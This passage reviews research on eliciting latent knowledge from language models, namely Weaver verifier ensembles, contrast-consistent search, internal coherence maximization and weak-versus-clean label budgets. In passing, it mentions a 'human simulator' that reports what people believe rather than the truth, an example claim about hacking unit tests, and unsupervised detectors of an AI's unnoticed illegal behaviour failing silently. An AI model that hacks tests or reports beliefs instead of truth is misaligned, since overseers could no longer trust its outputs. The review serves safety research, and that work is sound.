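Weaver needs far fewer clean labels than ordinary training, but it does need some. The development set contains 1% of the test questions, or about five to ten per benchmark. One known answer is enough to mark all 100 candidates for a question, so these few questions yield hundreds of labelled examples. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead, average accuracy was 79.0%. It rose to 84.5% with 1% of the questions and 87.5% with 5%, and then stopped improving. (The main results also used 1%, so the paper's figures for this setting don't quite agree.)

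Saad-Falcon and colleagues also relied on clean labels to choose the verifiers. They took the reward models from leaderboards that rank such models against known answers, and they excluded any that did no better than random selection on the benchmarks' training questions.

The label model still makes good use of the unlabelled answers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the verifiers' scores using 1% of the questions, it averaged 66.2% on MATH500, GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro, compared with 85.2% for Weaver. But turning scores into votes loses information, which lowered performance by 2.9 to 6.4 points in a supervised test.

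*FUSE* (2026) addresses the same problem without labels, using only the table of verifier scores to choose a correct answer. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) adapts Weaver to arranging objects in space and lets verifiers abstain.

### Whose knowledge is it?

Weaver fits the definition of elicitation in one respect, because it leaves Llama's parameters unchanged and can only choose among answers Llama has already written. A majority vote can't replace Weaver, because the vote returns the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. For 37% of the GPQA questions, fewer than a tenth of the large model's samples were correct.

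But a correct answer among 100 samples doesn't prove that the model had the relevant knowledge. On multiple-choice questions with four options, 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Llama 3.1 8B got only 28.3% of the GPQA questions right on its first answer, but 95.2% had at least one correct answer among its 100 samples. The much stronger 70B model produced at least one correct answer for only 81.0%. The smaller model's higher score probably came from more varied answers, not greater knowledge of science. MATH500 is better evidence because its problems have no listed options, so a random guess is unlikely to be right.

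The ability to recognize the right answer also came largely from other models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested a method in which a model checks its own answers in detail. It averaged 66.9%, slightly below the first answer. Another method, which is close to using a model's own answers as labelling functions, had Llama 3.3 70B judge its own answers on several separate aspects and counted the approvals. It averaged 71.6%, just below the majority vote. Neither method weighted its votes with a label model, so a better combination might have recovered more. Still, Weaver is best described as eliciting knowledge from a group of models, many of which learned from human judgements that were not in Llama's training data.

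### Several prompts are not several witnesses

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also compared asking one verifier several times with asking several verifiers once. They used known answers to find the most accurate verifiers, then tested them on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU Pro. The average accuracies were:

| | Reward models | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, one prompt | 78.2 | 76.9 |
| Best model, five prompts | 77.0 | 75.4 |
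| Five best models | 82.3 | 81.3 |

Using five prompts with the best model did slightly worse than using one prompt, while using five different models improved accuracy by about four points. Varying the prompt can cancel errors caused by its wording, but not errors caused by what the model has learned.

Arora and colleagues measured this overlap. For pairs of GPT-J prompts, they divided the number of examples that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. They got about 40–42%, compared with 25% for two independent prompts that are each 60% accurate. That comparison overstates the dependence, because less accurate prompts overlap more by chance. The chance figure is 33% at 50% accuracy, and similar prompts were only about 37% accurate on one of the three tasks. Their label model provides better evidence. On nine tasks it found dependencies between the chains, and accounting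 for them improved accuracy by an average of 2.2 points.

Suppose five prompts to one model are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally common. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the answer is 98.6% likely to be right. If the prompts always give the same answer, the probability is still 70% when they agree. A label model that assumes independence infers accuracy from agreement, so in this second case it would estimate each prompt's accuracy at 100%.

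Different models are not fully independent either. Of the 14 smaller reward models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues list, nine have names showing that they are built on Llama 3 models, the same family that wrote the answers. Reward models also tend to share biases from their training, such as a preference for longer answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, and they attribute this partly to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions. The average correlation between verifiers' scores was only about 0.03, but this average includes easy questions, so it can hide shared errors on the hard ones.

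Weaver's basic label model nevertheless assumes conditional independence. This did little visible harm on benchmarks where good verifiers agree mainly because they are right. But in the vault example, a human simulator would call the diamond safe however we phrased the question.

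## What can be elicited with no external labels?

Weaver picks answers using 33 other models and a few questions with known answers. Other methods try to do without either, and replace labelling functions with consistency constraints, such as the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. A labelling function gives evidence about the label of one example, while a constraint only rules out some combinations of labels, so the rest of the information has to come from the pretrained model.

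### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's internal activations instead of its output.

1. Add both possible answers to each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Run both statements through the model and record the activations.
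2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
3. Train a linear probe to turn the activations into a probability that the statement is true. This training uses no labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of *p*⁺ and the "No" statement *p*⁻, the loss for that pair is

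(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the confidence term, on the right, penalizes the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. It would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 if the probe gave both 0.5, and 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 if it gave both 0.9. To answer the question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

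However, a probe that gave "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 would also have a loss of 0.05. The loss treats the two statements alike, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Label models have the same ambiguity and resolve it by assuming that most sources are more accurate than chance. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two readings' accuracies, which requires knowing some true answers.

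They also suggest a way to tell which group is false without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts the joined statement in is then the false one. This would work only if the model can evaluate such combinations. It would work just as well for a probe that had found what some person believes, because that person's beliefs would follow the same logic.

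Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS had an accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction that made them choose each answer equally often, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to prompt wording.

Burns and colleagues came closer to testing for latent knowledge when they began the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the models were unaffected, and correct answers in the same position had similar effects, so UnifiedQA may have been confused by the unusual prompt rather than imitating the false answers.

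### Many features satisfy the same constraint

Any set of answers to a list of yes-or-no questions satisfies the CCS constraint, as long as each "No" statement gets the opposite label to its "Yes" statement. The constraint therefore can't identify the correct set of answers.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can have zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, and does the reverse for "No". The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find such a probe. Which property the trained probe tracks depends on the activations, the prompt and the optimization.

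Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the effect of a distracting feature by randomly adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of film-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods had learned to detect which word had been added, and so had many runs of CCS.

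In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the statement, so this doesn't prove that the probes had detected a representation of Alice's beliefs.

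In another experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. It showed her classifying texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers about companies, out of dislike for capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but on new texts about companies, almost half predicted Alice's wrong answer and the rest predicted the correct topic.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) helps explain why CCS finds prominent features. On film reviews, CCS was 87% accurate with both terms of the loss, 81% with only the confidence term and 60% with only the consistency term. The probe can only give probabilities near 0 or 1 if the activations vary a lot along its direction, so the confidence term favours high-variance directions. Truth is often one of them, because the two statements in each pair differ in truth by design. This fits an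 earlier result from Burns and colleagues, who averaged 70.1% accuracy by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences within pairs, which ignores the consistency term.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar pairs of activations and normalizing each group separately, which should remove distracting features. Another option is to add more logical constraints, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can satisfy the same constraints as knowledge. The human simulator's answers in the vault example would also be logically consistent.

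### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a requirement that random properties are unlikely to meet. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

*U* = α × Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

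Each probability is the one the pretrained model assigns to the label *yᵢ* of example *xᵢ* when its prompt contains the other examples and their labels. The constant α balances the two parts of the score. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could label every example "True", which would make each label easy to predict.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
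- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Opposite claims must have opposite labels, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. Two of these classify honesty and correct code differently, so the labels are hard to predict from one another. In the other two, honesty and correct code are either both harmless or both harmful. The model assigns a higher probability to both being harmless because of what it has learned about the word "harmless". ICM can therefore resolve the ambiguity that CCS leaves open, because "True" and "False" already have meanings for a language model, unlike a direction in its activations.

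It is impractical to check every labelling of a large dataset, so ICM builds one up step by step.

1. Give a few randomly chosen examples, such as eight, random labels, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, usually one with a logical link to an example that already has a label. The algorithm can also return to earlier examples.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the other labelled examples.
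4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the permitted labels for the two examples and keep the combination with the highest score. This can overturn an earlier mistake.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

The last step lets the search accept a temporary drop in score early on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when *T* = 10 but less than a 1% chance when *T* = 1.

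Like the Dawid–Skene procedure, ICM repeatedly revises labels using a model that depends on the other labels. But ICM has no separate sources to compare, so its evidence comes entirely from what the model learned in pretraining.

### Matching human and benchmark labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels that ICM produced and compared them with models trained on labels from people or benchmarks.

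| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels on three tasks. On Alpaca, it beat training labels that each came from one person. Alpaca's test labels were the majority view of four people, so ICM predicted typical human preferences better than individual annotators' labels did. This doesn't show that the model knew something people didn't.

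The blog task is more relevant to that question, because the correct answers are known but people are bad at guessing them. Five annotators were only 60% accurate. The model evidently had an ability these annotators lacked, and ICM elicited it without their labels.

ICM's labels were also more useful than their accuracy alone would suggest. When correct labels were randomly corrupted until they were as accurate as ICM's, models did worse with them than with ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

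They then used ICM to help train a chatbot from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so they used a variant that divides the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one part and relabels the part left out. For each of 5,000 pairs of replies, ICM labelled which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the chatbot with reinforcement learning.

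On average, this chatbot scored as well as one whose reward model was trained on production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. But the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they measure quality only as that model rates it. When Wen and colleagues tested the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models directly, the ICM version was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, but more accurate than one trained on 512.

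ICM fails when the concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, asking the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining connects good poetry with the word "sun". They add that people would still have to choose the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

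### How much the search contributes

Much simpler methods come close to ICM on the same datasets. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. The random labels can't teach the task, but the examples show the model what kind of answer to give.

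Bootstrapping uses the model's own predictions as the examples in the next prompt, after removing contradictions. It closed 83–100% of the gap. It also needs much less computation than ICM, whose computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

But with about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, models trained on correct labels improved by roughly ten points, while the unsupervised methods mostly stayed the same or fell to near chance. Correct labels probably teach the model something new at that scale.

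Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA result isn't fully unsupervised, because the consistency rule uses the benchmark's labels to decide which answers must have the same label. For example, the rule requires the claims that London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are each the biggest European city without a national government to be all true or all false. If the model labels the London claim false because London is a capital, the rule determines the other three labels.

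They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone with no correct labels would not have known when to stop.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account in which the pretrained model supplies the missing supervision. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model. ICM maximizes a closely related quantity.

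The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most popular individual answers. In their example, 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% dip fries in ketchup, but only 17.5% do both. Mayonnaise is less popular for each food, but the same 30% of people use it for both, so mayonnaise with both is the more coherent choice.

Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy when a method combines coherence with some labelled examples. The bound is best when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They caution that a good worst-case bound doesn't make coherence the best method in practice. Under their definition, maximizing coherence will also favour a set of common misconceptions over the truth if the model assigns the misconceptions a higher probability.

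Too much optimization can hurt performance even on simple math problems. In the best setting, a small Llama model improved from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires correct answers.

### When another feature is more salient than truth

The datasets in these experiments were favourable in other ways too. Truth was usually the most salient feature, the training sets were roughly balanced, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these advantages in turn. They tested CCS, PCA, several kinds of prompting and some new combinations on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

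They first gave the smaller model two solutions to each math problem, one right and one wrong, and added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Unusual punctuation lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because the model attends less to these features than to a professor's opinion.

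When the prompt asked whether political claims were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Cluster-norm, a remedy that normalizes groups of activations separately, did not appreciably reduce the professor's influence on CCS or PCA.

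In weak supervision, this corresponds to inferring the wrong latent variable. A label model estimates whatever latent variable best explains the rules' votes, and we only assume that this variable is the label we want. If most of the rules for checking political claims responded to party slogans, the label model would estimate the claims' political leaning instead of their accuracy.

### When most examples have the same label

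Someone looking for malicious code will probably have many harmless examples and few malicious ones, without knowing which are which. Canavan and colleagues imitated this situation with sequences of computer commands, making 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences safe. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5.

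When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. Scores were already low with balanced data, which the shorter write-up, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes partly to salient distractions such as answer length.

CCS has a weakness here because it subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" statements. Suppose, as an idealization, that every true statement has the value +1 along the truth direction and every false one −1. If a share *q* of the claims is correct, the "Yes" statements have an average of 2*q* − 1 and a variance of 4*q*(1 − *q*) along that direction. The variance is 1 when *q* = 0.5, about 0.04 when *q* = 0.99 and zero when *q* = 1. So when nearly all the claims are correct, subtracting the average removes most or all of the truth signal, while other features keep their full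 strength.

As this predicts, CCS and PCA did much worse on math when all the training solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did at least as well as with balanced data, even though the same arithmetic predicts failure in that case too. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising.

Label models can also go wrong if they assume the wrong class balance. MeTaL and FlyingSquid take the class balance as an input, so users can correct it using a small labelled sample, but CCS has no such input.

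### When a question has no definite answer

Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with value judgements about political questions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give the math solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in between. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the math solutions. This share is near 100% when a method gives extreme scores only to the math solutions, and 50% when it scores both kinds of claim the same way.

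No unsupervised method reached 60%, although some were good at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones. CCS largely learned to separate math from politics. Bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

A labelling function could abstain on such claims. CCS effectively removes this option, because its confidence term gives a loss of 0.25 when the probe assigns 0.5 to both a claim and its negation, but only 0.01 when it assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. Even if the probe could detect that a question had no answer, training would push it towards a confident output.

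### Ensembles and easier tasks

Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways to make the methods more robust. In one, they combined up to 256 probes, some with random directions and others from PCA, hoping the consensus would track truth. An ensemble of PCA probes avoided the confusion with political leaning but still confused toxicity with sexual explicitness. A consensus helps only if the most prominent feature the probes share is the one we want.

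The other approach was to add labels from an easier task, comparing the size of two numbers, to guide the search towards truth. A probe trained only on this task reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the command sequences with the larger model, regardless of how many training sequences were safe. With the smaller model it reached only 0.67. Mixing the easy labels with CCS, or using them to weight an ensemble, helped in only some tests. No technique was reliable on any of the three challenges.

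These tests did not include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and the models answered without reasoning first. Canavan and colleagues also used correct answers to choose which layer of the model to probe and which end of the scale meant "true", which made the tests easier than a real application might be. In detecting illegal behaviour by an AI that people wouldn't notice, for example, there might be no correct answers to check against. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail without anyone noticing until the consequences were catastrophic.

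## How many clean labels are still needed?

Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to choose which layer of a model to probe, although most of the methods they tested train without labels. Developers using weak supervision similarly rely on clean labels to choose a student's settings and decide when to stop training, but they seldom count those labels among the ones their method needs. Zhu and colleagues, who compared the RoBERTa models described earlier, spent most of that paper measuring how much the success of weak supervision depends on these clean labels.

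### Validation labels as training data

Zhu and colleagues tried five ways of training a RoBERTa-base student on weak labels, using eight datasets from *WRENCH*. The simplest was ordinary fine-tuning. The more elaborate ones included COSINE, in which the student also learns from its own predictions, and L2R, which weights the training examples so that the student does well on clean validation labels. They chose the settings using clean validation labels, using validation labels from the same rules that labelled the training data, or at random.

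All five methods produced students that beat the weak labels when the validation labels were clean. With weak validation labels, the students barely beat the weak labels and were no better than students with random settings.

Suppose the weak labels are 80% accurate. One student copies them all, so it is also 80% accurate. Another corrects half of the errors and makes no new ones, so it is 90% accurate. If we validate against the weak labels, the first student scores 100% and the second 90%, so we would pick the first, even though it is less accurate.

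Only a few clean labels are needed for this purpose. With a handful per class, the methods usually did better than their weak labels, and the benefit levelled off at about 30 per class. Choosing between two students takes much less information than training one. Suppose one student is 85% accurate and another 80%, and that on 15% of examples only one of them is right. Then 20 random clean labels are enough to pick the better student just over 70% of the time, and 100 labels about 90%.

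But a team that has these labels can also train on them. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa directly on the full validation sets, it beat every weakly supervised method on almost every dataset. With fewer than five clean examples per class, the weakly supervised method COSINE was ahead. With ten per class, fine-tuning only a small number of parameters had overtaken it on three of the four text-classification datasets. On the two relation-extraction datasets, direct training often needed 10 to 20 examples per class. To find names in text, it needed at most 50 labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other, where COSINE had trained on 115,000 weakly labelled sentences. The directly trained models used fixed settings, so they needed no validation labels.

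A team can also train on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones. After this second step, plain fine-tuning did about as well as COSINE and L2R, or better, with much less computation. The figures below, from a replication by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Stronger Than You Think*, show accuracy in percent with 5 and 50 clean labels per class.

| Dataset | Clean only (5) | Weak only (5) | Weak, then clean (5) | Clean only (50) | Weak only (50) | Weak, then clean (50) |
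|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb reviews | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Question types (TREC) | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| Average | 63.8 | 74.1 | 78.3 | 86.2 | 76.7 | 87.0 |

Even the "weak only" students used the clean labels to decide when to stop training. Weak labels are clearly worth having when there are five clean labels per class, but with 50 they add less than a point on average, and someone still has to write the rules.

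Clean labels helped most when they differed from the weak ones. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean examples on which the two labels agreed. Performance was best when this share was around 50% and fell substantially when it was above 70%. In a random sample, the share equals the accuracy of the weak labels, so if the rules are 80% accurate, most of the clean labels only confirm what the student has already learned. An annotator has to label examples to find the ones where the weak label is wrong, and would expect to find about 20 in every 100.

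The study covered only English text and mostly simple rules. Zhu and colleagues also note that people who know the weak labels' error rate in advance may be able to choose some settings without clean labels.

### Harder tasks and the crossover point

Zhang and colleagues reply that the old benchmarks are too easy. Most have only a few classes, similar in size, and require little expertise, and some of the rules are poor. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has more classes, less balance between them, and tasks that require specialist knowledge. They measure the **crossover point**, the number of clean labels at which a student trained only on those labels matches the better of the two weakly supervised students ("weak only" and "weak, then clean"). On four of six older datasets, the crossover point was below 200 labels. On the harder tasks it was much higher.

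| Task | Classes | Crossover point (clean labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from bank customers (Banking77) | 77 | Above 1,000 |
| Product reviews (Amazon31) | 31 | Above 1,000 |
| Unfair terms of service (Claude9) | 9 | Not reached with 200 |
| ChemProt, original rules | 10 | About 800 |
| ChemProt, improved rules | 10 | About 1,600 |
| Voice-assistant requests in Chinese and Japanese | 18 | Above 1,000 |
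| Voice-assistant requests in Norwegian | 18 | Above 1,500 |

Better rules moved the crossover on ChemProt. Some of the original keywords matched parts of other words; "not", for example, matched "notable". Zhang and colleagues fixed these, dropped a rule that was often wrong, and accounted for the distance between the chemical and the protein in the text. Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but accuracy on the covered examples rose from 55% to 63%. The new crossover is less certain than it looks in the table, though. It is based on F1, and the paper reports two different accuracies for the clean-only student with all 1,607 labels, 81.6% in one results table and 61.3% in another. If the higher figure is right, weak labels added only 0.4 points of accuracy with that many clean labels.

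The voice-assistant results show that rules, unlike hand-labelled examples, can be reused to label new data. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated the Chinese and Japanese requests into English, applied the existing English rules to the translations, and trained students on the original requests with the resulting labels.

The crossover points look closer to Zhu and colleagues' results when we count labels per class, although a team that pays for labels cares about the total. With 77 classes, 10 labels per class come to 770, and 1,000 labels are only about 13 per class.

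A crossover point also says nothing about the size of the lead before it. On Amazon31, weak labels added 2.5 points with 363 clean labels but only 0.7 points with about 1,450. On Banking77, they made a large difference:

| Clean labels (Banking77) | Clean only | Weak, then clean |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 23.6 | 56.5 |
| 125 | 37.8 | 66.7 |
| 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| 500 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 |

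With weak labels, the student needed 250 clean labels to reach 75.2%, which the clean-only student reached with 500. However, the people who wrote the Banking77 rules had looked at about 250 labelled examples, which the table leaves out. Counting those, both students used about 500 clean labels. A sensible team would also train on the examples it had used to write the rules, which would probably restore most of the weakly supervised student's lead.

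Claude9 may be the best case for weak supervision. More than 90% of its sentences contain no unfair term, so 200 random labels include fewer than 20 examples of the eight unfair kinds in total, but experts can write rules that target those kinds. With 200 clean labels, weak supervision raised average F1 across the nine classes from 34.7 to 58.2, although overall accuracy was about 91% with or without it.

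### Dividing a budget

Few teams have to choose between only weak labels and only clean ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, ask how to divide a fixed budget between them. A clean label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10, in an invented currency. The weak labels come from Qwen1.5-0.5B, and the student, Llama 3 8B, trains on them first and on clean labels afterwards. Averaged over five yes-or-no tasks, the best strategy depended on the budget:

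- **Up to $64:** buy only weak labels. The money would not buy enough clean labels to train on.
- **About $256 to $512:** buy both. There is enough for the student to learn most of what the weak labels can teach, after which a dollar does more good if it buys clean labels.
- **From $1,024:** buy only clean labels.

The paper's detailed results, which cover three of the tasks, let us work out what to buy. With $257, the best mixture was about 90% weak labels. If *n* is the total number of labels, the cost is

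0.9*n* × $0.10 + 0.1*n* × $1 = $0.19*n*

so $257 buys about 1,350 labels, of which 1,215 are weak and 135 clean. Nine labels in ten are weak, but more than half of the money goes on clean ones. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Budget | Weak labels | Clean labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | about 1,215 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
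| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

At $1,025, weak labels took up only about 4% of the budget in the best mixture, which hardly conflicts with the advice to buy only clean ones. Accuracy varied by one to three points between runs, so the exact proportions matter little.

Mallen and Belrose also found ways to raise accuracy without spending more. With a budget of $257, buying clean labels for the examples the student was least certain about after weak training raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. With $65, putting two weakly labelled examples in each prompt raised it from 70% to 75%. They suggest that the examples make the task more salient to the model. Accuracy depended on the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning, but hardly on the quality of those in the prompt.

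Larger models needed fewer clean labels. On questions from MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 clean examples did not reliably elicit what Llama 3 8B knew, but they elicited most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this result weak evidence, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o mini to answer questions and the fine-tuning methods differed. But it fits the earlier evidence that a few examples can elicit what a model already knows. These models are from 2024, and today's much stronger models may need even fewer examples on questions of this difficulty.

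Mallen and Belrose, unusually, counted validation labels as part of the budget, but not the 8,000 clean labels used to train the weak supervisor. Leaving these out is reasonable if the supervisor stands in for a person who already has some expertise, but a team that had to train its own supervisor would have very different costs because it would also have to pay for those labels. They also found the best mixtures by comparing test scores, which someone with only $257 to spend could not do.

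### More recent results

Weak labels can also do harm. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, to label three kinds of medical image. Their students trained on a mixture of these weak labels and experts' clean ones. The crossover came at about 100 clean labels for tissue samples, between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. Beyond it, adding weak labels made the students worse. These are the results for tissue samples, measured by AUROC:

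| Clean labels | Clean only | With 50,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

A simple model explains the crossover. The avoidable error of a student trained on *n* clean labels falls roughly as *a*/*n*^β. A student trained almost entirely on weak labels keeps its supervisor's systematic error, δ, however many weak labels it gets. The two are equal when

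*n* = (*a*/δ)^(1/β)

If β is ½, halving the supervisor's systematic error quadruples the crossover. The model assumes that the student learns all of the supervisor's systematic errors, so it leaves out pseudolabel correction.

The method of combining weak and clean labels also matters. Xu and colleagues gave every example equal weight, so 100 clean labels among 50,000 weak ones made up 0.2% of the training loss. Zhu and colleagues trained their students on the clean labels last, and reported that the other combinations they tried did considerably worse. The harm in the table therefore comes partly from mixing the labels, and would probably be smaller if the students had trained on the clean ones last.

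Xu and colleagues turn their result into a rule for deciding whether to use weak labels. A team compares a student trained only on clean labels with the weak supervisor, using 10 to 50 clean validation labels, and adds weak labels only if the supervisor scores higher. The rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 settings.

In reward modelling, a few hundred clean labels can bring out judgements that a model can't express. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe on 500 pairs of chatbot replies for which people had chosen the better one. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs for training a chatbot. Qwen3-0.6B was right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance, when asked directly which reply in a pair from the Nectar dataset was better. A probe on its activations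 was right 75.3% of the time.

They report that chatbots trained on the probe's labels consistently beat chatbots trained directly on the same 500 pairs. We should treat this with some caution, because a language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged the results. They tested five language models as judges on HH-RLHF, the dataset they used for the comparison with equal numbers of clean labels, and none agreed with people much more often than chance. They did not include Qwen2.5 14B in that test.

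Clean labels from a different task can replace some of those for the target task. In strategy games, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained some student models on weak labels that had passed their filter and others on the same number of correct labels. The models trained on filtered weak labels did better in eight of twelve comparisons. But the filter had learned from correct labels on other data.

### Clean labels that nobody counts

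A method that trains without clean labels can still need them for validation. According to *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), developers typically use a held-out validation set to choose between algorithms, settings and saved versions of a model. If a paper reports only the option chosen, readers may not notice that the choice relied on clean labels.

Several of the earlier elicitation methods relied on correct answers in this way, for example to choose the direction of a CCS probe or the verifiers for Weaver. Wen and colleagues used ICM to train models without provided labels, but a user who knew no correct answers might not know when to stop the search.

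These choices require very little information. Choosing the best of 16 prompts takes at most four bits. Choosing the direction of a probe takes only one, but that bit can determine whether the probe's output matches the truth or its opposite. A few bits may also be enough to choose truth over another salient feature.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they selected their models, how much the selection relied on clean data, and how many clean labels a simple method would need to do equally well. *Position* (2026), a computer vision paper, similarly proposes that developers who call their methods unsupervised disclose details such as whether they tuned any settings on the evaluation data.

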